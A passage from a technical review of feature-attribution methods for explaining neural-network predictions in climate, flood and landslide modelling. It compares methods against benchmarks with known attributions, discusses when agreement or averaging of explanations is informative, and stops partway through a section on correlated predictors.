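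The researchers trained a neural network with six hidden layers on 900,000 of the maps. On the other 100,000, it explained slightly more than 99% of the variance, compared with 65% for linear regression. They needed this accuracy because the known attribution is for the formula F, while the methods explain the network. If the network had learned F badly, a faithful explanation of the network would look wrong. Some mismatch is still possible. The Lorenz-63 network of Higgs and colleagues was even more accurate, yet it depended on its inputs in partly wrong ways.

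For each test map, the researchers calculated the correlation between the true attribution and each method's explanation. The correlation averaged about 0.8 for input times gradient, integrated gradients, occlusion and the basic rule of layer-wise relevance propagation (the z-rule). It averaged about zero for the gradient and SmoothGrad.

A single cell shows how the gradient can be so far from the correct attribution. Suppose a cell's contribution rises by 2 per degree up to 1 °C above average, then falls by 1 per degree. At 1.5 °C above average, the contribution is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, and integrated gradients and occlusion both return this value. The gradient is −1. It correctly measures sensitivity, because slightly more warming would reduce the prediction, but it has the opposite sign to the attribution. Input times gradient gives 1.5 × −1 = −1.5, so it also fails in cells where the slope has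 changed sign.

Four of the methods gave similar attributions, and these were close to the truth. The gradient and SmoothGrad also gave similar attributions, but theirs were wrong. A modeller who ran only those two and integrated gradients would have seen a two-to-one majority for the wrong attribution.

The agreement among the four successful methods is also weaker evidence than it appears. Mamalakis and colleagues point out that all four multiply the input by some version of the gradient. Two of them, input times gradient and the z-rule, are equivalent in networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for a negative total and pass a positive total on unchanged. For a function that adds up separate effects Cᵢ(xᵢ), integrated gradients and occlusion must also give the same result, since both reduce to Cᵢ(xᵢ) − Cᵢ(0). The benchmark shows that these methods can recover an additive attribution,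 but it contains no interactions, so it can't show whether they would agree, or be right, about a flood model in which rain matters more on wet soil.

### Circles and squares

The image task that revealed the α1β0 rule's missing signs uses a different kind of network and tests more methods. Each image is 65 by 65 pixels and contains circular and square frames that vary randomly in size and position but never overlap. The network is convolutional, a type designed to find shapes in images. It learned from 450,000 images and reached just over 99% accuracy on 50,000 others. The true attribution, measured against a blank image, gives every frame pixel a score of the same size, with opposite signs for circles and squares.

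Mamalakis and colleagues compared nine attribution methods with it. Five of them are new here:

- Deep Taylor decomposition passes relevance back through the network by approximating each unit with a straight line, starting from a nearby point where the unit has no relevance.
- PatternAttribution uses the training data to estimate which part of each unit's input carries useful signal, and passes relevance back along that part.
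- Deep SHAP calculates approximate Shapley values for small pieces of the network and combines them.
- A composite LRP rule uses the z-rule in some layers and α1β0 in others.
- A "flat" variant of the composite rule also spreads relevance evenly in the lowest layers, which blurs the map.

The comparison found three kinds of failure, and none was confined to a single method:

| Method | Correlation with the true attribution | Noisy gradients | Lost sign | Blind to zero inputs |
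|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite LRP | 0.8–0.9 | No | No | Yes |
| Composite LRP, flat variant | about 0.7 | No | No | No |
| Deep SHAP | 0.5–0.6 | Yes | No | No |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5–0.6 | Yes | No | With a zero baseline |
| Input times gradient; LRP z-rule | 0.5–0.6 | Yes | No | Yes |
| PatternAttribution | about 0.4 | No | Yes | No |
| LRP α1β0; Deep Taylor | 0.1–0.2 | No | Yes | Yes |

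The correlations come from a few example images, but the researchers found a similar ranking across many images, with the composite rule the most faithful and α1β0 the least.

As a network gains layers, its gradient changes more abruptly from one pixel to the next, which makes gradient-based maps noisier. The noise was moderate in this network, which had fewer than ten layers. The same researchers also trained a network almost twice as deep to count atmospheric rivers, and there the noise made the gradient-based maps unreadable.

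The methods that lose the sign give circles and squares the same sign. When the researchers used the methods to explain why the network had rejected the other answer, the α1β0 rule gave every frame a negative sign, and Deep Taylor returned nothing because it works only for positive outputs.

To test for blindness to zero inputs, the researchers subtracted 1 from every pixel, which changed the frames from 1 to 0 and the background from 0 to −1. They adjusted the constants in the network's first layer to compensate, so every prediction stayed the same. Only the units had changed, as in a switch from kelvin to Celsius. The maps from Deep SHAP, PatternAttribution and the flat variant stayed similar, but the other six attribution methods now gave the inside of every frame a score of zero. Most of those six highlighted only the outlines, as if the network had not used the areas it was comparing.

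Six of the nine methods agreed, a clear majority that included the composite rule, the most faithful method before the shift. They agreed because they all used a baseline of zero, which no longer represented a blank image after the shift. Later work by Mamalakis and colleagues treats attribution as ill-defined without a specified baseline. On that view, the six methods correctly compared each frame pixel with a pixel of the same value, and the mistake would be to read the result as a comparison with a blank image.

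On the unshifted images, input times gradient, the z-rule, integrated gradients and Deep SHAP also produced similar maps, but these were less faithful than the composite rule's, with correlations of 0.5 to 0.6 compared with 0.8 to 0.9. A modeller who chose the explanation that most methods supported would have passed over the composite rule.

### Counting the methods that really are separate

In ReLU networks, Deep Taylor decomposition is equivalent to the α1β0 rule, and input times gradient is equivalent to the z-rule, so only seven of the nine attribution methods are distinct. When Deep Taylor and α1β0 both mark the circles as evidence for squares, the modeller has one result, and the agreement shows only that the two programs work as intended. This corresponds to the row in the probability example where one method always gives the same result as the other.

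Other pairs of methods overlap without being identical. According to Sarpong and Commey, one version of DeepLIFT, a method that passes differences from a baseline back through a network, approaches integrated gradients as the differences become small. *XALIGN* compares KernelSHAP, TreeSHAP and LIME, which also overlap. TreeSHAP is a fast method for computing Shapley values for decision trees. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by fitting a weighted linear formula to sampled combinations of inputs, and is essentially LIME with different weights. If all three agree, the modeller can be fairly confident that sampling error did not produce the result, but has learned much less about whether the approach the methods share suits the model.

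Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), in *Order in the Court*, measured how much a shared construction raises agreement. They explained the predictions of language models on five datasets and compared the methods' rankings of words using Kendall's rank correlation. This is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders. For DistilBERT, the more complex of their two types of model, the results were:

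| Pair of methods | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP, which builds on it | 0.39–0.55 |
| DeepLIFT and Deep SHAP, which builds on it | 0.45–0.60 |
| Average for pairs without this link | 0.11 |

The researchers left the related pairs out of their averages for this reason. Including them would have raised the reported agreement without making the explanations any better. Names are a poor guide to which methods are related. Grad-SHAP and Deep SHAP both approximate Shapley values, but their correlation was only 0.28 across both types of model.

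Neely and colleagues argued against a common practice in language research, in which researchers proposing a new method cited its correlation with established methods as evidence that it was faithful. They objected that there is no good reason to treat any established method as the standard, and that a complex prediction may have several equally faithful rankings of its inputs. They concluded that rank correlation can evaluate a method only when the true ranking is known. Their experiments had no true rankings to compare against, so the low correlations they found don't show which methods were wrong, or whether any were.

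### Failures that methods share

Methods with different formulas can still fail together. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, tested methods that send relevance back through image-recognition networks using modified rules instead of the ordinary gradient. They randomised the networks' layers, starting with the last and working backwards. The last layers turn the detected shapes into a decision, so a faithful explanation should change when those layers are randomised. The maps from Deep Taylor, α1β0, PatternAttribution, guided backpropagation and several others barely changed, apart from an occasional reversal of every sign. DeepLIFT was the only one of the modified methods they tested that passed.

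For rules that use only positive contributions, they proved why this happens. Suppose each layer has two units. Going down one layer, the first unit passes 70% of its relevance to the first unit below and 30% to the second. The second unit passes on 40% and 60%. An analyst can start from either unit at the top, depending on which output needs explaining. The share of relevance that reaches the first unit is then:

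| Layers passed | Starting from the first output | Starting from the second output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.610 | 0.520 |
| 3 | 0.583 | 0.556 |
| 6 | 0.572 | 0.571 |

Each layer mixes the relevance again, and without negative values nothing can cancel the mixing. After enough layers, the explanation is nearly the same whichever output the analyst chose. For one photograph, the α1β0 explanations for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical.

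The proof doesn't cover PatternAttribution, but Sixt and colleagues found the same failure there, mainly through experiments. If PatternAttribution and α1β0 agree about a deep network, they may agree because neither reflects the layers that determined the output. Methods that use the ordinary gradient or only run the model on altered inputs do not have this problem.

Some results are common to almost every method, including those that only run the model. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, discuss suppressor variables, inputs that have no statistical relationship with the outcome but help a model to correct another input. A hydrologist might recognise the following version. A pressure sensor on a riverbed registers the weight of the water plus the weight of the air above it. To predict the water depth, a model subtracts a barometer reading a from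 the sensor reading s:

f = s − a

Suppose air pressure at this site is unrelated to depth. On a day when the depth is average and air pressure is 3 units above average, the sensor reads 3 units too high, and the model correctly predicts an average depth. With average readings as the baseline, integrated gradients and Shapley values both assign +3 to the sensor and −3 to the barometer. The barometer looks as important as the sensor, although the hydrologist could learn nothing about the river's depth from the barometer alone.

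Haufe and colleagues list SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients, LRP and permutation importance among the methods that give weight to suppressors, and regard this as a basic defect. It is a defect if the purpose is to discover what affects river depth. The scores still describe the model accurately, because the model does subtract the barometer reading. Agreement between any number of method families would confirm that the model uses the barometer, but would not show that air pressure affects the river.

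### What SHAP and integrated gradients cannot guarantee

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), by Bilodeau and colleagues, shows that little follows from agreement between SHAP and integrated gradients when the model could be almost any function. These two methods are probably the most tempting pair to compare, since SHAP comes from game theory and integrated gradients from calculus.

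The theorems apply to every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline. It is linear if its attribution for a sum of models is the sum of its attributions for each model, so when a prediction adds up separate effects, each input's score depends only on that input's effect. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

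Two hypothetical flood models each add an effect of rain to the effects of other inputs. In model A, the effect of rain rises steadily as rainfall increases. In model B, it rises faster and then falls, which could happen if river gauges tended to fail in the worst storms and the model learned from their low readings.

| Rain index | Effect in model A | Effect in model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
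| 8 | 3.2 | 5 |
| 10 | 4 | 4 |
| 11 | 4.4 | 3.5 |

On a day when the index is 10, with a baseline of no rain, integrated gradients and Shapley values both give rain a score of +4 in each model. Both calculations are correct, but slightly more rain would raise the forecast in model A and lower it in model B. A hydrologist who took the score to mean that more rain would increase the predicted flood would be wrong about model B, and checking the score with the second method would not reveal the error.

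Bilodeau and colleagues proved a general version of this. For moderately rich model classes, such as neural networks, inferring a model's behaviour from a complete and linear attribution can be no better than random guessing. They also showed that every complete and linear method can give the same misleading attribution for a single model. Using SHAP and integrated gradients together, or adding a third such method, would not reveal the error in that case.

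Sarpong and Commey summarise the result as a proof that no attribution method can meet a few reasonable requirements at once, which would make disagreement between methods inevitable. A greater concern for modellers is that methods that meet the same requirements can agree and still be uninformative.

This is consistent with the sea-surface temperature benchmark, where integrated gradients came close to the truth. The benchmark tested how well methods recovered each cell's contribution relative to average conditions, and a complete and linear method is well suited to that. The theorem instead concerns using the same scores to infer how the prediction would respond to a change. It also describes only what can happen in the worst case, and gives no general error rate for models trained on real data.

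Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. For the two flood models, one extra run with the rain index at 11 is enough.

Knowing something about the model's shape also helps. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it rules out some patterns of prediction that the prediction alone leaves open. They proved that gradients are uninformative if the model could be any smooth function, and that SHAP is uninformative if it could be any decision tree. The result extends to a finite number of explanations. Gradients become informative when the model's slope and curvature have low upper limits, and SHAP does when the tree is shallow. If the hydrologist knew that the effect of rain could never change direction, model B would be impossible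 and the score of +4 would settle the question, which a second complete and linear method could not do.

### Acting on agreement and disagreement

Comparing methods from the same family mainly helps to find technical errors. If a sampled estimate of the Shapley values matches an exact calculation, the modeller took enough samples. If Deep Taylor and α1β0 give different results in a ReLU network, at least one of the programs has a bug or the two programs handle the network differently.

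Two methods can check each other's findings only if they answer the same question and make different errors. Such pairs are hard to find, because methods that answer the same question are often built in similar ways and so share errors. Methods from different families, like those that separated in the Lorenz-63 experiment, differ more in their errors but also in what they measure. For example, if the gradient and SHAP both rank rain first, the modeller has learned that the forecast is sensitive to rain and that rain accounts for much of the forecast's difference from the baseline, but only one method supports each finding.

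Integrated gradients and Shapley values are one of the better pairs to compare, provided the Shapley values are estimated by running the model on altered inputs and both methods use the same baseline. Noisy gradients can distort integrated gradients but not these Shapley values, which are more vulnerable to unrealistic combinations of inputs. If both methods rank the inputs the same way, that is good evidence that neither fault produced the ranking. The agreement supports a statement such as "relative to an average day, rain contributed most to this forecast", but not "more rain would have raised the forecast" or "rain caused the flood".

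Disagreement is also informative if the methods were used to answer the same question. In the probability example with independent errors, each method is right 70% of the time overall but only 42% of the time when the two disagree, so neither answer is safe to report. There is still an 84% chance that one of the two inputs identified is the true driver. The modeller has therefore cut ten candidates to two and can test each one by changing it in the model.

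*XALIGN* also recommends using disagreement to decide where to investigate, and the benchmarks support this advice more strongly than they support its interpretation of agreement. On the circles and squares, the α1β0 map looked convincing alone, and Deep Taylor would have agreed with it. Input times gradient gave a noisier map in which the circles and squares had opposite signs. An analyst who saw this conflict and knew that α1β0 drops negative contributions could have identified the faulty map without knowing the true attribution.

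## Does merging several explanations into one beat using a single method?

Comparing explanations, as in the circles-and-squares example, requires an analyst who knows what each method leaves out. Merging them is less demanding because a program combines the explanations by averaging, weighting or voting, and the modeller reads a single result. In most published tests, the merged explanation is more faithful than one from a method picked at random. Whether it is also more faithful than the best single method's explanation depends on how far the methods share errors and how the program combines the explanations.

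### How to merge explanations

Merging starts with putting each method's scores on the same scale. Otherwise the method with the largest numbers would dominate the result, since LIME's coefficients and SHAP's shares of a prediction can differ greatly in size. Rieger and Hansen (2019), in *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability*, were the first to average different methods' explanations of single image classifications. They divided each method's scores by their total so that the scores added up to 1.

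The two attributions for a hillside in the earlier landslide example already share a scale, because the sizes of each method's scores add up to 1. Averaging them still involves a decision about signs:

| Input | Method A | Method B | Average | Average ignoring signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Slope | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| Elevation | −0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |
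| River distance | −0.12 | −0.20 | −0.16 | 0.16 |
| Land cover | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.065 | 0.065 |

Both methods rank elevation third, but its average is zero, which puts it last. Ignoring signs keeps elevation in the explanation but hides that the methods disagree about whether it raises or lowers the landslide score. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) describes a compromise that averages the rankings and then moves an input down the list if the methods disagree about its sign.

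Scaling can also accidentally change a score's sign. A common formula subtracts the mean of a method's scores from each score and divides by their standard deviation. Method A's mean is 0.092, so land cover, at 0.08, becomes negative and appears to lower the landslide score. *NormEnsembleXAI* (Hryniewska-Guzik, Sawicki and Biecek, 2024) warns about this effect. Min-max scaling, which sets a method's lowest score to 0 and its highest to 1, has a similar problem. In Method A, it moves elevation to 0 and land cover to 0.42, although elevation has the larger effect.

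The next step is to combine the scores or the rankings. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, point out that several common rules choose the explanation with the smallest total distance from the methods' explanations, and differ only in how they measure distance. The mean minimises the total squared difference from the methods' scores, and the median minimises the total absolute difference. The Kemeny–Young rule works on rankings. For each method, it counts the pairs of inputs that the merged ranking puts in the opposite order, and it minimises the total.

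Other voting rules give points for each rank. The Borda count adds up each input's ranks, and the input with the lowest total ranks first. Reciprocal rank fusion adds up 1/(c + rank), where c is a constant, and the input with the highest total ranks first. For example, three methods might rank the five inputs of a flood model in the order rain, soil wetness, slope, snow, temperature, while a fourth gives the same order except that rain comes last.

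| Rule | Rain | Soil wetness | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count | 1 + 1 + 1 + 5 = 8 | 2 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 7 | Soil wetness |
| Reciprocal rank fusion, c = 0 | 1 + 1 + 1 + 1/5 = 3.2 | 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 + 1 = 2.5 | Rain |
| Kemeny–Young | 4 reversed pairs if first | 6 reversed pairs if first | Rain |

Rain loses first place in the Borda count because of one very low rank. *Explainable AI Insights for Symbolic Computation* (2023) used reciprocal ranks with c = 0 to avoid this kind of effect. With c = 60, a common setting, soil wetness narrowly comes first again.

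The Kemeny–Young ranking is hard to compute for long lists, such as the hundreds of regions in an image. *What are the best systems?* (2022) recommends the Borda count as an approximation that takes less computation. For a flood model with eight inputs, a computer can try all 40,320 possible orders.

None of these rules accounts for whether the methods are related. If the three methods that rank rain first belong to the same family, they may all make the same error, which the vote would then count three times.

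### What averaging guarantees

Averaging has one firm guarantee. Write t for the correct explanation, eᵢ for the explanation from method i, and ē for the average of all the methods. Then

eᵢ − t = (eᵢ − ē) + (ē − t)

Square both sides, add up over the inputs, and take the mean over the methods. The cross term, 2(eᵢ − ē)·(ē − t), disappears, because the methods' deviations from their own average cancel out. This leaves

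mean of |eᵢ − t|² = |ē − t|² + mean of |eᵢ − ē|²

where |…|² is the sum of the squared differences. Rearranging gives

error of the average = mean error of the methods − spread of the methods

The spread can't be negative, so the average's error is never larger than the methods' mean error. Rieger and Hansen derived this result for explanations. *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues, 2024) extends it to weighted averages and relates it to a 1994 theorem by Krogh and Vedelsby about combining neural networks.

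Here is an example with three inputs and three methods:

| | Rain | Soil wetness | Temperature | Squared error | Squared distance from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct explanation | 4 | 1 | 0 | – | – |
| Method 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.67 |
| Method 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 18 | 8.67 |
| Method 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 4.67 |
| Average of the methods | 2.67 | 1.67 | 0.67 | 2.67 | – |

Subtracting the spread of 5.33 from the mean error of 8 gives the averaged explanation an error of 2.67. A modeller who picks one of the three methods at random can expect three times as much error. The averaged explanation also puts the inputs in the right order, which methods 2 and 3 do not. But method 1 is exactly right, so merging it with the other two gives a worse result than using it alone.

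Bhatt and colleagues conclude from a similar inequality that combining explanation functions works better than using one alone. In general, this is true only in comparison with a typical method. An average can also beat the best method if the errors point in opposite directions. For example, if the correct explanation is (4, 1, 0), then (5, 1, 0) and (3, 1, 0) are both wrong, but their average is correct.

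A modeller can calculate the spread without knowing the correct explanation. Since the error of the average can't be less than zero, the methods' mean error must be at least as large as their spread. If one correct explanation exists, a large spread therefore proves that the methods' mean error is large. A small spread is much less informative, because methods that share an error will also give similar explanations.

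### Errors that the methods share

Suppose each method's score for an input is off by a bias b, which all the methods share, plus a random error with variance σ². If the random errors of any two methods have correlation ρ, the variance of the average of m methods is

(1/m²) × [mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ²] = σ² [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m]

The expected squared error of the average is b² plus this variance. The table shows how much of σ² remains:

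| Correlation between errors | 1 method | 3 methods | 10 methods | Unlimited methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

When the errors of different methods have a correlation of 0.5, averaging ten methods does slightly worse than averaging two independent ones. Averaging also does not reduce the bias b. For example, an average of the α1β0 and Deep Taylor maps of the circles and squares would still show circles as evidence for squares, no matter how many more such maps the analyst added.

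Experiments by Decker and colleagues fit this pattern. They merged between two and seven methods for an image classifier and measured infidelity, the squared gap between the change in output that an explanation implies and the actual change when part of the image is altered. Infidelity fell from 2.69 with two methods to 2.46 with three, but only to 2.43 with seven. Combining different types of method helped somewhat. Infidelity was 2.82 for three gradient-based methods, 2.92 for three methods that alter the input, and 2.76 for all six together.

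### Tests on image classifiers

Early results for plain averaging were good. Rieger and Hansen hid parts of photographs in order of importance and measured how quickly five networks lost confidence in their classifications. An average of five methods beat the best single method on four of the networks and tied on the fifth. The largest gain raised the score from 77.8 to 81.1.

Decker and colleagues found that plain averages did less well. They also tested a weighted average that adapts to each prediction. Their program blurs 50 random areas of the image, each covering a fifth of it, and records how the output changes. It then finds the weights, none negative and all adding up to 1, for which the merged scores best match those changes. The researchers evaluated the result on 200 new areas per image, for 500 photographs and seven explanation methods. Lower infidelity is better:

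| Network | Best single method | Plain average | Optimised weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 2.604 | 2.661 | 2.390 |
| ResNet18 | 2.916 | 2.928 | 2.595 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.478 | 0.479 | 0.443 |
| DeiT | 0.385 | 0.449 | 0.335 |
| SwinT | 0.367 | 0.377 | 0.335 |

The plain average did worse than the best single method on all five networks, though sometimes only slightly. The optimised weights beat the best single method on all five, but they had an advantage because they were fitted to the same measure used to score them. They still won on ResNet18 when the researchers replaced pixels with zeros instead of blurring them. When the researchers instead removed the 10% of pixels ranked most important, the optimised weights did worse than guided backpropagation, and weights chosen to make the explanation stable did better than both.

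An explanation is stable if it changes little when the input changes slightly. Pirie's *Towards Ensemble Explanation Strategies and Solving the Disagreement Problem in XAI* also proposes giving more weight to stable explanations, but this can favour the wrong method. Guided backpropagation was the most stable of the seven methods that Decker and colleagues tested for stability on ResNet18, perhaps partly because its pictures barely depend on a network's trained weights.

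How explanations are merged can matter as much as whether they are merged. Hryniewska-Guzik and colleagues merged twelve explanations of an image classifier in a dozen ways. On a masking test where lower is better, the merged explanations scored between 0.022 and 0.078, while the single methods averaged 0.051. A modeller who chose an unsuitable scaling formula or combined the scores by taking their minimum could do worse than the average single method. The researchers did not report the best single method's score, so we can't tell whether any merged explanation beat it.

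They also tested a merging program that learns from outlines people drew around the object in each photograph. Its explanations pointed to the object better than the typical single method's did (0.81 against 0.72), but their masking score was twice as bad, at 0.102. Training the program on human outlines made its explanations more plausible but less faithful. A landslide researcher who tuned a merged explanation to match expert opinion could also make it less faithful.

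### Voting after removing some of the methods

In April 2026, Xu, Anguita and colleagues, in *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations*, reported a direct comparison between merging and the best single method. They explained image classifiers with ten methods, ranked square patches 14 pixels wide, and replaced the 20 highest-ranked patches with an average value. A lower score means that masking did more damage, as it should if the ranking is right. The table gives results for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and DermaMNIST, a set of skin images:

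| Explanation | ImageNet | DermaMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Best single method | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Simple average of all ten | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| Borda count, all ten | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Borda count after filtering | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| Reciprocal rank fusion after filtering | 0.30 | 0.48 |

Simple averaging lost to the best method on both datasets, and the Borda count became clearly better only after filtering. The filter comes from the theory of voting, which guarantees good results if each ranking is an independent, noisy copy of one true ranking. The noise has to follow a particular pattern:

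P(π | π\*) ∝ exp(−γ d(π, π\*))

Here π is a method's ranking, π\* is the true ranking, d is the distance between them, and γ controls how quickly large errors become rare. Nobody knows π\*, so Xu and colleagues substitute the merged ranking:

1. Take the top n methods and merge their rankings for each image.
2. Measure how far each method's ranking is from the merged one.
3. Compare these distances with the exponential pattern, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.
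4. Keep the smallest n that passes.

This checks whether the methods scatter around their own consensus in the expected way. It doesn't show whether the consensus is right, so methods that share a bias could easily pass. Xu and colleagues also do not explain how they selected the top n methods. If they ranked them by masking score, some of the gain came from discarding poor methods, and voting may have added little. Averaging the same filtered methods would have helped to show how much voting added, but they report no such result.

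The gain from merging also depends on the measure. On a second ImageNet test, which tracks whether masking changes the predicted class, the best single method did better than filtered Borda (0.34 versus 0.37, where lower is better).

Xu and colleagues argue that independence matters less than the noise pattern, because training separate models on separate data made no meaningful difference to merging. But that experiment made only the models more independent, not the methods. Several of the ten methods are closely related, and Sarpong and Commey list two of them, guided backpropagation and deconvolution, among the methods that fail the test with random weights.

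These results may apply better to climate maps, which resemble images, than to landslide or flood models with a dozen inputs. Neighbouring patches of a photograph contain much of the same information, so swapping two of them in the ranking rarely matters, but swapping rain and slope could change a study's conclusion. Masking is also harder to interpret when inputs depend on each other, because replacing slope with its average while leaving the other terrain inputs unchanged may describe a hillside that can't exist.

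The image studies also discard signs. Rieger and Hansen kept only positive evidence on ImageNet, while Decker and colleagues and Xu and colleagues used absolute values. A hydrologist usually needs the sign to tell whether snow cover raises or lowers a flood forecast.

### WISCA and tabular data

Banegas-Luna, Pérez-Sánchez and Martínez-Cortés (2025), in *WISCA*, tested merging on tables of numbers, the usual format for susceptibility models. They built six artificial datasets with 10 to 75 inputs each, and used only three or four of those inputs to calculate the outcome. One outcome, for example, was

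y = sin(x₆₀) + cos(x₅₈) + tanh(x₅₆) + x₁

with 56 other inputs that had no effect. They trained six types of model on each dataset, including a neural network and a random forest, which is a large collection of decision trees.

WISCA merges local explanations, such as SHAP and LIME, with global ones, such as permutation importance. It applies min-max scaling, averages each local method's scores over all the records, and gives more weight to records that the model predicted confidently or accurately. For a yes-or-no prediction with probability p, the weight is

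1 − 4p(1 − p)

A prediction with p = 0.5 has a weight of 0, and one with p = 0.9 has a weight of 0.64. For numerical predictions, the weight shrinks as the error grows. The drawback for flood modelling is that if the model is least accurate in extreme floods, the merged explanation will mostly describe ordinary days.

The researchers scored each explanation by how high it ranked the inputs that determined the outcome. WISCA beat or matched the other merging rules on most datasets, and on the two numerical outcomes it was the only rule that ranked all of these inputs first for every model. Simple averages and votes also did fairly well. The geometric mean, which multiplies scores together, failed because a single zero makes an input's merged score zero. Averaging ranks did badly because some methods gave many inputs a score of exactly zero, so their order was arbitrary.

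WISCA's rankings closely resembled those of the most successful single method, which was usually permutation importance or a measure based on random forests. The study does not show that merging improves on that method, but with merging, the modeller does not have to know in advance which method will be most successful.

The test was also easier than one on real environmental data, because Banegas-Luna and colleagues drew every input independently, whereas rain, soil wetness and river flow rise and fall together. As in the sea-surface temperature benchmark, they scored the explanations against the formula that generated the data rather than against the models.

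In *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI*, Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo (2025) merge LIME, SHAP and a rule-based method after scoring each for faithfulness, stability and simplicity. They set a lower standard for merging, aiming mainly for the merged explanation to avoid the worst score on any of the three measures. Merging then serves to protect against a bad choice of method, which the error formula also supports.

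### Averaging answers to different questions

The error formula assumes that every method estimates the same correct explanation, but the Lorenz-63 experiment showed that methods from different families do not. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) criticises merging schemes for assuming that consensus is always desirable and achievable.

Averaging explanations can mislead, as the toy flood model from earlier shows. Its gradient was 3 for rain and 2 for soil wetness, while integrated gradients gave 2 and 3 with an ordinary day as the baseline. The average is 2.5 for each input. For rain, that is neither the effect of a slight increase nor rain's share of the difference from an ordinary day. The average also makes the inputs look equally important, although each method ranks one clearly above the other. The two explanations differ because they measure different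 things, so averaging them removes information.

WISCA is open to this objection because it mixes local and global explanations. Herbinger and colleagues note that the two describe fundamentally different aspects of a model, and that researchers typically compare only explanations of the same kind.

Some averages have a clear meaning. For the toy model, integrated gradients gives (3, 3) with a baseline of zero and (2, 3) with the ordinary day as the baseline. The average, (2.5, 3), adds up to 5.5, which is the forecast of 6 minus the mean prediction for the two baselines, 0.5. The average therefore explains how the forecast differs from that mean. Averaging repeated SHAP runs is also sound, since the runs estimate the same quantity and differ only because of sampling.

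Decker and colleagues partly answer the objection for other combinations. They optimise the weights so that the merged explanation predicts how the output changes when parts of the input are blurred. The original methods no longer need to answer the same question, because the program uses them only to make that prediction. But a modeller with a dozen inputs could often measure such effects directly by changing each input and rerunning the model.

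Merging two explanations can even create an error that neither contains. In the circles-and-squares task, a correct map gives squares +1 and circles −1, while the α1β0 rule, which loses the signs, gives both +1. Averaging the two maps gives squares +1 and circles 0, as if the network had ignored the circles. An analyst who read the maps side by side, as Mamalakis and colleagues recommend, would at least notice the conflict.

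## What happens when predictors are correlated and many models fit equally well?

The explanations all describe the same trained model, whether an analyst reads them side by side or merges them. Training again from a different random starting point might produce a model that predicts equally well but relies on different inputs. This is most likely when the inputs are correlated, as they nearly always are in environmental data.

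### Two problems with one cause

Environmental predictors are often correlated. Rainfall tends to rise with elevation because mountains force air upwards, where it cools and drops its moisture. Neighbouring cells on a map of sea temperature have similar values because the same currents and weather reach both. Distant regions can also vary together, as when El Niño changes rainfall thousands of kilometres from the tropical Pacific. A modeller with a table of a dozen inputs can remove one of a correlated pair. This does not work for maps, as *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience* (Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues, 2025) points out, because a single cell means little by itself and deleting cells would destroy the spatial patterns that the model needs.

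Correlation can make explanation methods less faithful. Suppose a flood model returns the higher of the readings from two neighbouring river gauges, and on one day both read 5. Occlusion replaces one reading at a time with 0, but the model still returns 5 because the other reading is unchanged. Both gauges score zero, although the prediction depends entirely on them. Replacing one input at a time is also more likely to create unrealistic combinations when the inputs are correlated.

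Correlation also allows equally accurate models to rely on different inputs, which is a problem even if the explanation method is perfectly faithful. Suppose rain r and elevation e in a landslide dataset both average zero and are nearly equal on every hillside. Three susceptibility models then give almost identical predictions. On a hillside where both inputs equal 2, with average conditions as the baseline, their attributions are:

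| Model | Prediction | Rain | Elevation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 3r | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| B: 3e | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| C: 1.5r + 1.5e | 6 | 3 | 3 |

For model A, input times gradient, integrated gradients and occlusion all give rain 6 and elevation 0. So does SHAP, if it fills in absent inputs from the whole dataset. The gradient also ranks rain first. All five methods are right about model A, but none of them uses information about B or C, so their agreement cannot show that another model would have fit the data equally well. The choice of model matters once rain and elevation stop varying together. If the climate becomes wetter, model A predicts more landslides and model B predicts no change, because elevation has not changed.

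If SHAP filled in absent inputs only from similar records, it would give rain and elevation a value of 3 each in all three models, because each input can be inferred from the other. The explanation would then be the same for every model, but it would not show that model A ignores elevation.

### A benchmark with stronger and stronger correlation

To find out which of the two problems matters more, Krell and colleagues extended the additive sea-surface temperature benchmark, in which the correct attribution is known. Their maps have 460 ocean cells. They started from the correlations between cells in real observations and strengthened them in steps:

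new correlation = (1 − w) × old correlation + w

The weight w rises from 0.1 to 0.9, giving nine levels of correlation. The first step raises a correlation of 0.2 to 0.28 but weakens negative correlations, turning −0.3 into −0.17, so the researchers checked that correlations became stronger overall in absolute value.

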